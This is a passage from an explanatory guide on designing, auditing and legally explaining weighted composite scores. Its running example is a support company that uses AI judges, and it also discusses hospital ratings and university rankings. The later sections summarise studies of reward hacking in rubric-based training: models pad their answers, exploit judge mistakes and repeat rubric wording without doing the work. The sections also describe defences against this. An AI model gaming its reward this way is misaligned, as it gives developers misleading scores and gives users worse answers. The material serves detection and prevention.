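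A composite score avoids this problem because the formula computes the total from the criterion scores alone. The support company could still run the regression on the separate overall verdict it uses as a second check. A poor fit would mean reviewers shouldn't treat the four marks as the judge's reasons for that verdict.

### Are the criteria and weights justified?

Whether accuracy should count twice as much as policy compliance is a value judgement. Tests can show the consequences of that choice and where people disagree, but a named person at the company has to be responsible for it and able to defend it.

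One useful test is to vary the weights and see which decisions stay the same. With four criteria, there are 12 ways to move 0.05 of the weight from one criterion to another.

| Draft | Composite | Range over the 12 changes | Changes that leave the outcome the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.875 | 0.850–0.900 | 12 |
| B | 0.750 | 0.725–0.775 | 12 |
| C | 0.750 | 0.700–0.800 | 9 |

Drafts B and C have the same composite, but C's outcome is more fragile. Reducing the weight on policy compliance by 0.05 is enough to release C, the reply with the forbidden refund, which is another argument for the policy gate. Draft B stays held under all these changes, but not under every reasonable set of weights. Its composite is 1 − 0.5w, where w is the weight on accuracy, so it is sent whenever w is 0.44 or less. The swing-weighting exercise gave accuracy a weight of 0.40, which would release B. A manager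 who wants B held must therefore justify a weight above 0.44.

A panel can check whether the weights match what people consider essential. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, use the content validity ratio, which the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975. Each of N experts votes on whether a criterion is essential, and the ratio is

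CVR = (n − N/2)/(N/2),

where n is the number who vote yes. It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that a majority consider the criterion essential. If five support agents all vote for accuracy and policy compliance, four vote for completeness and one for tone, the ratios are 1, 1, 0.6 and −0.6. That is close to the order of the company's weights.

Even when the order is right, the rubric can be too forgiving. Aich and colleagues also measure how much of the score an answer can keep after completely failing one essential criterion. For the company, the worst case is completeness. An answer that fails it completely can still score 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 and pass, although the panel called that criterion essential.

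Problems like this also occur in rubrics written by experts. Aich and colleagues had GPT-5.5 play all five members of a panel that voted on which criteria were essential. In 10 of 48 rubrics, the criteria with larger weights tended to be the ones the panel considered less essential. With so few votes, a slightly negative correlation can arise by chance, so the finding doesn't prove that those ten rubrics were wrong, but it is a good reason to check a rubric with real experts.

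Asking a model to find the fault in a rubric is less reliable. The researchers damaged rubrics in eight ways and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to identify the damage, if any. It was right 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as undamaged. A simple classifier using measures such as the content validity ratio identified the type of damage 75.0% of the time, but it could compare each damaged rubric with the original, which an auditor usually doesn't have.

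### Compare outcomes across groups

Weights that seem reasonable can still put some groups at a disadvantage. Suppose the system sends 88% of replies to 400 customers who write in English straight away, but only 80% of replies to 400 who write in Spanish. The standard error of the difference is about 2.6 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The company can split the gap between the groups' average composites by criterion:

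S̄₁ − S̄₂ = Σ wₖ(x̄₁ₖ − x̄₂ₖ).

If English replies score higher by 0.01 on accuracy, 0.02 on completeness and 0.32 on tone, the weighted gaps are 0.005, 0.003 and 0.032, and tone accounts for 80% of the total. Spanish-speaking reviewers should re-score tone. They may find that the replies are colder, in which case the drafting model needs attention, or that the judge scores polite Spanish too low. The company should also compare how often each group's good replies are held and how often its bad ones are sent, since the groups could have equal release rates but different error rates.

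For decisions about people, the relevant group may depend on sensitive data such as ethnicity or health. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds an article to the EU's AI Act that allows companies to process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in AI systems. Companies must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. For systems outside the high-risk category, the article permits these checks but doesn't require them.

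### US hospital star ratings

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main US public health insurance programmes, rates hospitals from one to five stars. *Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating Methodology for Public Release in CY 2021* (2021), a briefing by the Association of American Medical Colleges, describes the method CMS used until 2020. The method combined 51 measures in seven groups. Mortality, safety, readmission and patient experience each had a weight of 22%, and effectiveness, timeliness and efficient use of medical imaging each had a weight of 4%.

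Those weights were public and looked simple, but a latent variable model set the weights within each group. This statistical model treated all the measures in a group as reflections of one hidden quality, estimated that quality from how the measures rose and fell together, and gave the most weight to the measures that followed it most closely. If the correlations changed in new data, the weights changed too, even though nobody had decided to change them.

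In a group of eight measures with a total weight of 22%, equal shares would give each measure 2.75% of the overall score. If the model put 90% of the group's weight on one measure, that measure would count for 19.8%. In 2018, Rush University Medical Center in Chicago learned that its rating was due to fall from five stars to three. Its staff traced the drop largely to the safety group, where the most heavily weighted measure had changed from a broad measure of patient safety to complications after hip and knee replacements. CMS postponed the release of the new ratings.

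CMS overhauled the method for the 2021 ratings. It replaced the latent variable model, which was hard to interpret, with a simple average within each group and set the weights in advance (American Hospital Association, 2022). It also merged three groups into one and put the group scores on a common scale, according to the National Law Review. A hospital can now work out how each measure affects its score, although fixed weights don't guarantee equal influence. If it objects to the weights, it knows that CMS chose them.

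An auditor who only recomputed the old ratings would have found no mistake, because CMS had applied its formula as designed. The fault was in how the formula set the weights, and the published table of seven groups did not show it.

### Legal duties to explain a score

The support company's decision to hold a draft for a few hours probably triggers none of the laws below. Those laws matter when a score affects a person's access to something important, such as a loan, a job or a phone contract.

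In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, give rejected credit applicants the right to the specific principal reasons for the decision. A lender can't simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary on the regulation says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The commentary also lets lenders choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either all applicants or those who scored at or just above the pass mark.

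In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. It also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A company that only supplies scores can therefore have duties to the people it scores, even though someone else makes the final decision.

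The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a woman who couldn't get a phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The scoring company told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this explanation insufficient. There were also clear signs that it was untrue, since the information she received showed that her credit standing was very good, while the actual profiling had classed her as not creditworthy.

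The CJEU ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it could be sufficient to explain how different personal data would have changed the result, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation.

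In the Austrian proceedings, a court-appointed expert had asked for much more: the woman's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that produced each value. The expert also wanted to check the company's account against a list of other scores from the same calculation. Trade secrets don't automatically prevent such checks. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains that a company may have to give the information to an authority or a court, which then weighs the interests involved. Confidential disclosure of this kind could also help a company that worries about applicants gaming published weights.

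Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people another right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, if the decision significantly affects a person who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must clearly explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide this right. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, notes that AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

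It is not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The European Union's 2026 amendments left the article and the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 unchanged, but they postponed the main rules for Annex III systems, including the article that classifies them as high-risk, to 2 December 2027. A person could argue that Article 86 already applies because it refers to the Annex III list, while a company could reply that no system on the list is legally high-risk yet.

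If a high-risk system is on the market before the postponed rules take effect, the Act will apply to its operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. On this wording, a private lender's old scoring system could stay outside Article 86 for years, though the GDPR would still apply. It is unclear whether a new set of weights counts as a significant design change.

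A table of weights alone would probably satisfy none of these duties, because it is the same for everybody.

| Duty | What a weight table lacks | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| US credit notice | The reasons for this applicant's rejection | The factors that cost the applicant most, in specific words |
| GDPR, as the CJEU interprets it | How the company used this person's data | The person's data and factor scores, and a plain account of what would have changed the result |
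| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI's role and the main elements of this decision | What the AI scored, what people decided and which factors were decisive |

A score is easy to explain when the factors are facts such as income or missed payments, but harder to explain when a language model supplies the scores. An applicant who is told "You scored 2 out of 4 for reliability" knows that they lost points for reliability, but not which statement or event led to the 2. The applicant needs that evidence to contest the score, and the company needs to have confirmed through testing that the evidence affected it.

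## Protect the score against gaming

So far, the support company's drafts have come from a model that wasn't trained on the composite score. If the company starts training the model on that score, or pays an outside agency a bonus for high-scoring replies, it will reward any change that raises the score, whether or not the change helps customers.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sets out why the cheapest changes are the most attractive. If a reply meets yes-or-no criterion k with probability pₖ, the expected composite is

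E[S] = Σ wₖpₖ.

In a weighted sum, raising pₖ by 0.1 always adds 0.1 × wₖ to the composite, however hard the improvement was and however bad the rest of the reply is. With the company's original weights, one more level of accuracy adds 0.10 and one more level of tone adds 0.025. Suppose that checking facts more carefully improves accuracy by one level in only one reply in ten, while a friendly closing line improves tone by one level almost every time. The fact-checking then adds 0.01 to the average composite and the closing line adds about 0.025, although accuracy has four times the weight. This example shows what the score rewards, but it doesn't prove that every training method will find the easiest points.

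Undeserved points can come from a fault in the judge, the rubric or the formula. The judge may credit a reply for something it doesn't contain, which is the only one of these faults that a better judge fixes. The rubric may omit something important. For example, none of the company's four criteria would penalize a reply that puts the right answer at the end of 900 words. The formula may let easily earned points offset a serious failure, as it did for Draft B.

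### Credit for things that aren't there

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model in training gains from its judge's mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge in one run for each field and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in another. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the verdicts but played no part in the training. Before training, the weaker judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the stronger judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

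Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the previous check. They then calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Some of the rise in the share of rejected credits with the weaker judge may not reflect more gaming. Once a model stops improving, it earns few new legitimate credits, so mistakes make up more of the total. But the answers also got worse on a separate test, HealthBench. With the weaker judge, the medical model's score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. With the stronger judge, the final score was 0.316. The share of rejected credits also rose by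 about 25 percentage points for larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the cause of each of 53,447 mistaken credits, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. The examples in the table show what each kind of mistake might look like in the support company's replies.

| Mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Giving credit when a reply meets only part of a criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the return address and the deadline, and the reply gives only the address. |
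| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The reply says "we'll sort this out", and the judge assumes that it offers a replacement. |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion asks for the delivery date, and the reply only discusses delivery in general. |

The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but the types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions, so better wording should help with either judge. Splitting compound criteria prevents the most common mistake. Requiring the judge to quote the passage that earns the credit should make it harder to credit something the text doesn't state.

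### A rubric that leaves something out

Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the stronger judge against the original model. The three models on the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't.

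In the ratings made without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The overall rating fell by 1.02.

The instructions in the second comparison favoured the original model. The judges without the rubric were told to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Training had produced longer answers with more false claims, which these instructions penalised. The instructions are reasonable for medical advice, but part of the reversal comes from changing the criteria.

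The balance of criteria in the rubrics may explain why the answers changed this way. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, those that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that require the judge to verify a claim or that forbid something. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should mention but can't list every way an answer might mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the link between these criteria and the worse answers is a correlation, because they didn't train a model on rubrics with a different balance.

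The support company's rubric is better balanced because accuracy and policy compliance, which together have 65% of the weight, both penalize things that shouldn't be in a reply. It mainly lacks a check on length, which the company could add with a criterion such as "answers the customer's main question in the first two sentences".

### Cheap points that offset a serious failure

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested the formula by changing how the criteria were combined while keeping their wording. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the HealthBench score under the criteria written for each question, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that the researchers kept out of training. These criteria measure whether the answer gets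 the main decision right for the particular person, for example by stating clearly that they need emergency care.

Training on a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0, and the answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model gave a 10,900-character reply that failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One of those criteria was that the referral should not be buried in a long text.

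The researchers could see the incentive before any training. Besides deleting the key recommendation from the original model's answers, they tried adding material. The table shows how each edit changed the score under the weighted sum, the original criteria in all-or-nothing groups, and the full ProRubric method.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Original criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
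| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

A harmless paraphrase changed each score by about a point, so the smallest figures mean little. If the effects simply add up, an answer that drops its key recommendation and names one more item gains 6.4 points under the weighted sum. The support company could try similar edits on 50 of its own drafts before it trains a model. If an extra paragraph of product facts raises the score more than a correct delivery date does, the model will probably learn to add such paragraphs.

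The next table shows what happened after training with different rewards.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with adjusted weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Original criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 35.1 | 36.3 |
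| One overall rating based on the original criteria | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Adjusting the weights didn't help against gaming at all. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, set the weights of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and penalized needless tests. Cutting the length of the answers by 42% barely helped.

Grouping helps because the price of a criterion now depends on the others in its group. If the criteria hold independently, raising the probability of criterion i improves the expected score at the rate

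W × Πpⱼ,

where W is the group's share of the total weight and the product runs over the other criteria in the group. Suppose the company groups completeness and tone, with a joint weight of 0.35. If replies are complete only 20% of the time, the rate for tone is 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.07, compared with 0.10 in the plain sum. Once 90% of replies are complete, it rises to 0.315. Friendliness pays little in an incomplete reply and a lot in a complete one.

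The all-or-nothing rule doesn't seem essential, since partial credit for each group and a single overall rating both worked about as well. All of these rewards avoid scoring each criterion on its own and adding up the results.

None of them brought appropriateness back to the original model's level. ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost. It still adds up the group scores, so extra material still raises the total, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the original model. The paper attributes the decline to the formula, while Mahmoud and colleagues attribute it to incomplete rubrics. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 points, about a third of the loss, so the formula explains only part of the decline. The formula's effect also varies by subject. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with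 7.5 for ProRubric, and in writing the weighted sum improved appropriateness by 16 points.

Both studies used small models (4 to 32 billion parameters) and relied on machine judges for their main results. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows how unreliable such judges can be. Two judges without a rubric chose between the original model and the one trained on the weighted sum. Both usually chose the original in medicine, but in science one chose it in 1.2% of the pairs it decided and the other in 90.3%.

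A company can also avoid the problem by training on good examples instead of a score. When the researchers fine-tuned the same 4B model on example answers, each the best of six by rubric score, its appropriateness rose to 66.3, but its score on a medical exam fell by 5.7 points. A support company with thousands of replies written by experienced agents has good material for this method.

### Stronger judges and held-out criteria

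In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the stronger judge sharply reduced mistaken credits and roughly halved the fall in overall quality. A stronger judge is therefore the best-supported defence, but using one throughout training takes a lot of compute, because it must judge every answer at every step. Training with a smaller judge and using a stronger one to check the model at intervals takes less compute.

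The stronger judge needs criteria that the training doesn't use, or it will miss whatever the rubric leaves out. The support company could ask, "Would this customer have to write again?" It should start checking early, because quality can drop quickly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* retrained its models to track the decline and found that appropriateness under the weighted sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps. The company also shouldn't use the held-out question to choose between many versions of the model, since the question would then become another target.

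Shan and Shao suggest other warning signs, including unusual correlations between criteria and a growing gap between rubric scores and human preferences. They also describe models that repeat the rubric's words, for example by writing "I have ensured safety" without doing anything to ensure it.

### Dropping criteria at random

A model gains most from exploiting a criterion when that criterion counts at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step, always keeping at least three. It scores all the answers to one prompt with the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable.

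Take two answers that each lead their rivals by 0.20. One owes its whole lead to a single criterion, and the other leads by 0.05 on each of four. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both leads shrink to 0.10 on average, and the training method's rescaling cancels out that change. But the leads don't vary equally from step to step. The variance is

f(1 − f) Σ wₖ²δₖ²,

where f is the share of criteria removed and δₖ is the answer's lead on criterion k. The standard deviation is 0.10 for the first answer and 0.05 for the second, so the reward for relying on one criterion is less dependable. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not as a proven explanation.

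Three sizes of Qwen3 were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, scored the trained models on other benchmarks. Its scores for the 8B model are below.

| Benchmark and share removed | Best score during training | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard, none | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard, about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
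| ResearchQA, none | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| ResearchQA, about 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. Across all model sizes, it raised late scores by at most 7.0 points on ResearchQA and 3.0 on HealthBench-Hard. On ResearchQA, the model trained without dropout peaked 10 points above the dropout model's late score, so stopping training at the right time helps more than dropout does. Removing 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse late score than removing none, as did giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differ most, perhaps because this weighting concentrates the reward on the criteria that the model is learning to exploit. Each result comes from a single training run.

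Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of random removal, because one copy can remain when the other is removed. With two copies and a 50% removal rate, both are removed only 25% of the time. Removing similar criteria together raises that to 50% and improved the stronger judge's scores at every model size.

The support company has only four criteria, so it could remove just one at a time. It should do this only in training, because if it removed criteria when deciding which replies to send, Draft C would get full marks and be sent whenever the policy criterion was removed.

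### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for loopholes before a model can exploit them. Their system, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a language model wrote for one question. An attacker model tries to write an answer that satisfies every criterion but contains a serious fault. If the answer gets full marks and a separate judge confirms the fault, another model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer model approves the new criteria. It runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without a revision.

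In one example, a rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also puts Paris in Asia gets full marks until the system adds a criterion for location.

The researchers tested the revised rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs with known preferences. The preferred answer scored higher in 77.1% of cases on average, compared with 70.1% for the unrevised rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria grew only from 4.36 to 4.66, so the improvement didn't come from a much longer list. Writing out the bad answers was important, since accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults.

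RubricArmor also gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons when it was used to train three small models. This is only indirect evidence that it reduces gaming, because the researchers didn't track mistaken credits or held-out criteria during training. The gains remained after adjusting for length and style, so padding is an unlikely explanation.

The support company can do the same by hand. Two employees could spend an hour trying to write the worst reply that still scores 1.00. They might produce the 900-word reply with the answer at the end, or one that answers every question correctly but tells the customer to phone a number that is always busy. Each such reply shows where the rubric needs a new criterion or clearer wording.

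### Detecting when gaming begins

To test a detector, researchers need to know when gaming began. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) made this possible by planting a known flaw in the reward. Their system, CHERRL, adds 0.5 to the ordinary score whenever an answer has a chosen feature, such as self-praise, particular words, a set format or a blessing. They dated the start of gaming to the point where the gap between the ordinary and boosted scores and the frequency of the feature had both passed set limits.

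Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the flaw in six of eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. It learned sooner when the rewarded feature appeared about as often in good answers as in bad ones. Blessings and particular words took 68 to 116 steps, while self-praise, which was more common in bad answers, took more than 450. This should worry the support company because apologies and thanks are normal in good replies. If the judge overvalues them, the drafting model may quickly learn to exploit this.

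Wang and colleagues then built an agent that searches the training logs for the change without seeing the planted bonus. It compares early and late answers, guesses what the shortcut is, measures how often it occurs and narrows down when it started. The best version found the start in all six runs, with errors totalling 120 steps, 82 of them in one run. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. Since gaming occurred in all six runs, the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had a single planted flaw, whereas a real judge may have several. The agent doesn't fix the reward, and somebody has to act quickly on its warning, because in five of the six runs the shortcut became at least 40 percentage points more common in the 100 steps after gaming began.

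Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no judge. At intervals, they show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how probable the model would find the same answers without the rubric. The signal is the average of

log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question, rubric),

divided by the length of the answer. It moves towards zero as the model learns to answer as if it had read the rubric. With the weaker judge, the signal peaked in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while the training judge's score kept rising until near the end. A developer watching only the training score would have had no reason to stop.

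But the panel's scores fell little after their peak. For three sizes of medical model, choosing the version with the highest training score lowered the panel's score by 0.45% to 1.81%, compared with at most 0.13% when using the signal. The panel applied the same rubric, so neither figure includes damage that the rubric doesn't measure.

### How a university raised its ranking

People respond to fixed weights too. In 2001, Clemson University in South Carolina set out to become one of the top 20 public universities in the U.S. News & World Report ranking, a weighted sum with published weights. By 2008 it had risen from 38th to 22nd. Catherine Watt, a Clemson administrator who had worked on the effort, described the methods at a conference in 2009, and Inside Higher Ed reported on her talk.

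The formula rewarded universities for classes with fewer than 20 students and counted classes of 50 or more against them. According to Watt, Clemson cut classes of 20 to 25 students to 18 or 19, but let larger ones grow, for example from 55 to 70. She also said officials rated other universities below average in the reputation survey that fed into the ranking. Clemson denied acting unethically.

A small example shows what the class-size formula missed. Suppose a department has two classes of 25 and one of 55. It moves six students from each small class into the large one, which leaves two classes of 19 and one of 67. The number of classes with fewer than 20 students rises from none to two, and the number with 50 or more stays at one. But the class size that the average student experiences rises from

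(25² + 25² + 55²)/105 = 40.7

to

(19² + 19² + 67²)/105 = 49.6.

The department's score has improved even though most of its students are now in larger classes. A different weight would change how much the department gained, but it could still raise its score this way. Replacing the cut-offs at 20 and 50 with the class size that the average student experiences would prevent this. U.S. News dropped class size from its formula in 2023.

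### Should the weights be public?

Hiding the weights would have made it harder for Clemson to work out how much a smaller class would raise its score. Secrecy can help when the people being scored get few attempts and little feedback, but it helps much less against anyone who can see many scores. If a draft's composite rises by 0.025 when its tone mark goes up by one level and nothing else changes, the weight on tone must be 0.10.

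Keeping the scoring rules secret does almost nothing to prevent gaming during training, because the model can learn them from its rewards. Mahmoud and colleagues' models saw only the questions, never the rubric, and Qwen3-4B found the bonuses in CHERRL without any description of them.

Keeping the formula secret also makes cheating and honest mistakes harder for outsiders to find. In 2022, Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, checked the figures behind the university's second place in the U.S. News ranking. He could tell which figures were worth checking because the ranking formula was public. Columbia had reported that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students, but Thaddeus estimated from its public class listings that the share was between 63% and 67%. Columbia later admitted errors in its data, and its rank fell to 18th.

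The case for publishing a score's criteria is strongest when the easiest way to raise the score is to do what it is meant to encourage. FICO, whose credit scores many US lenders use, publishes the approximate importance of its main categories, including 35% for payment history and 30% for amounts owed, but not the full formula. Someone who responds by paying bills on time becomes a better credit risk and raises their score. But people can change a criterion that merely predicts good outcomes, such as the length of a reply, without improving anything. If a criterion works only while nobody knows about it, hiding it is a temporary solution, and the designer should look for a better one.

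For most composites, it makes more sense to publish the criteria and weights and keep the checks secret. The support company can show its agency the whole rubric, so the agency knows what to improve and can challenge a wrong score. It should keep secret the anchor drafts, the held-out questions and which replies people will re-score. It should also replace the held-out questions from time to time, since an agency that sees enough results will eventually work out what they are.
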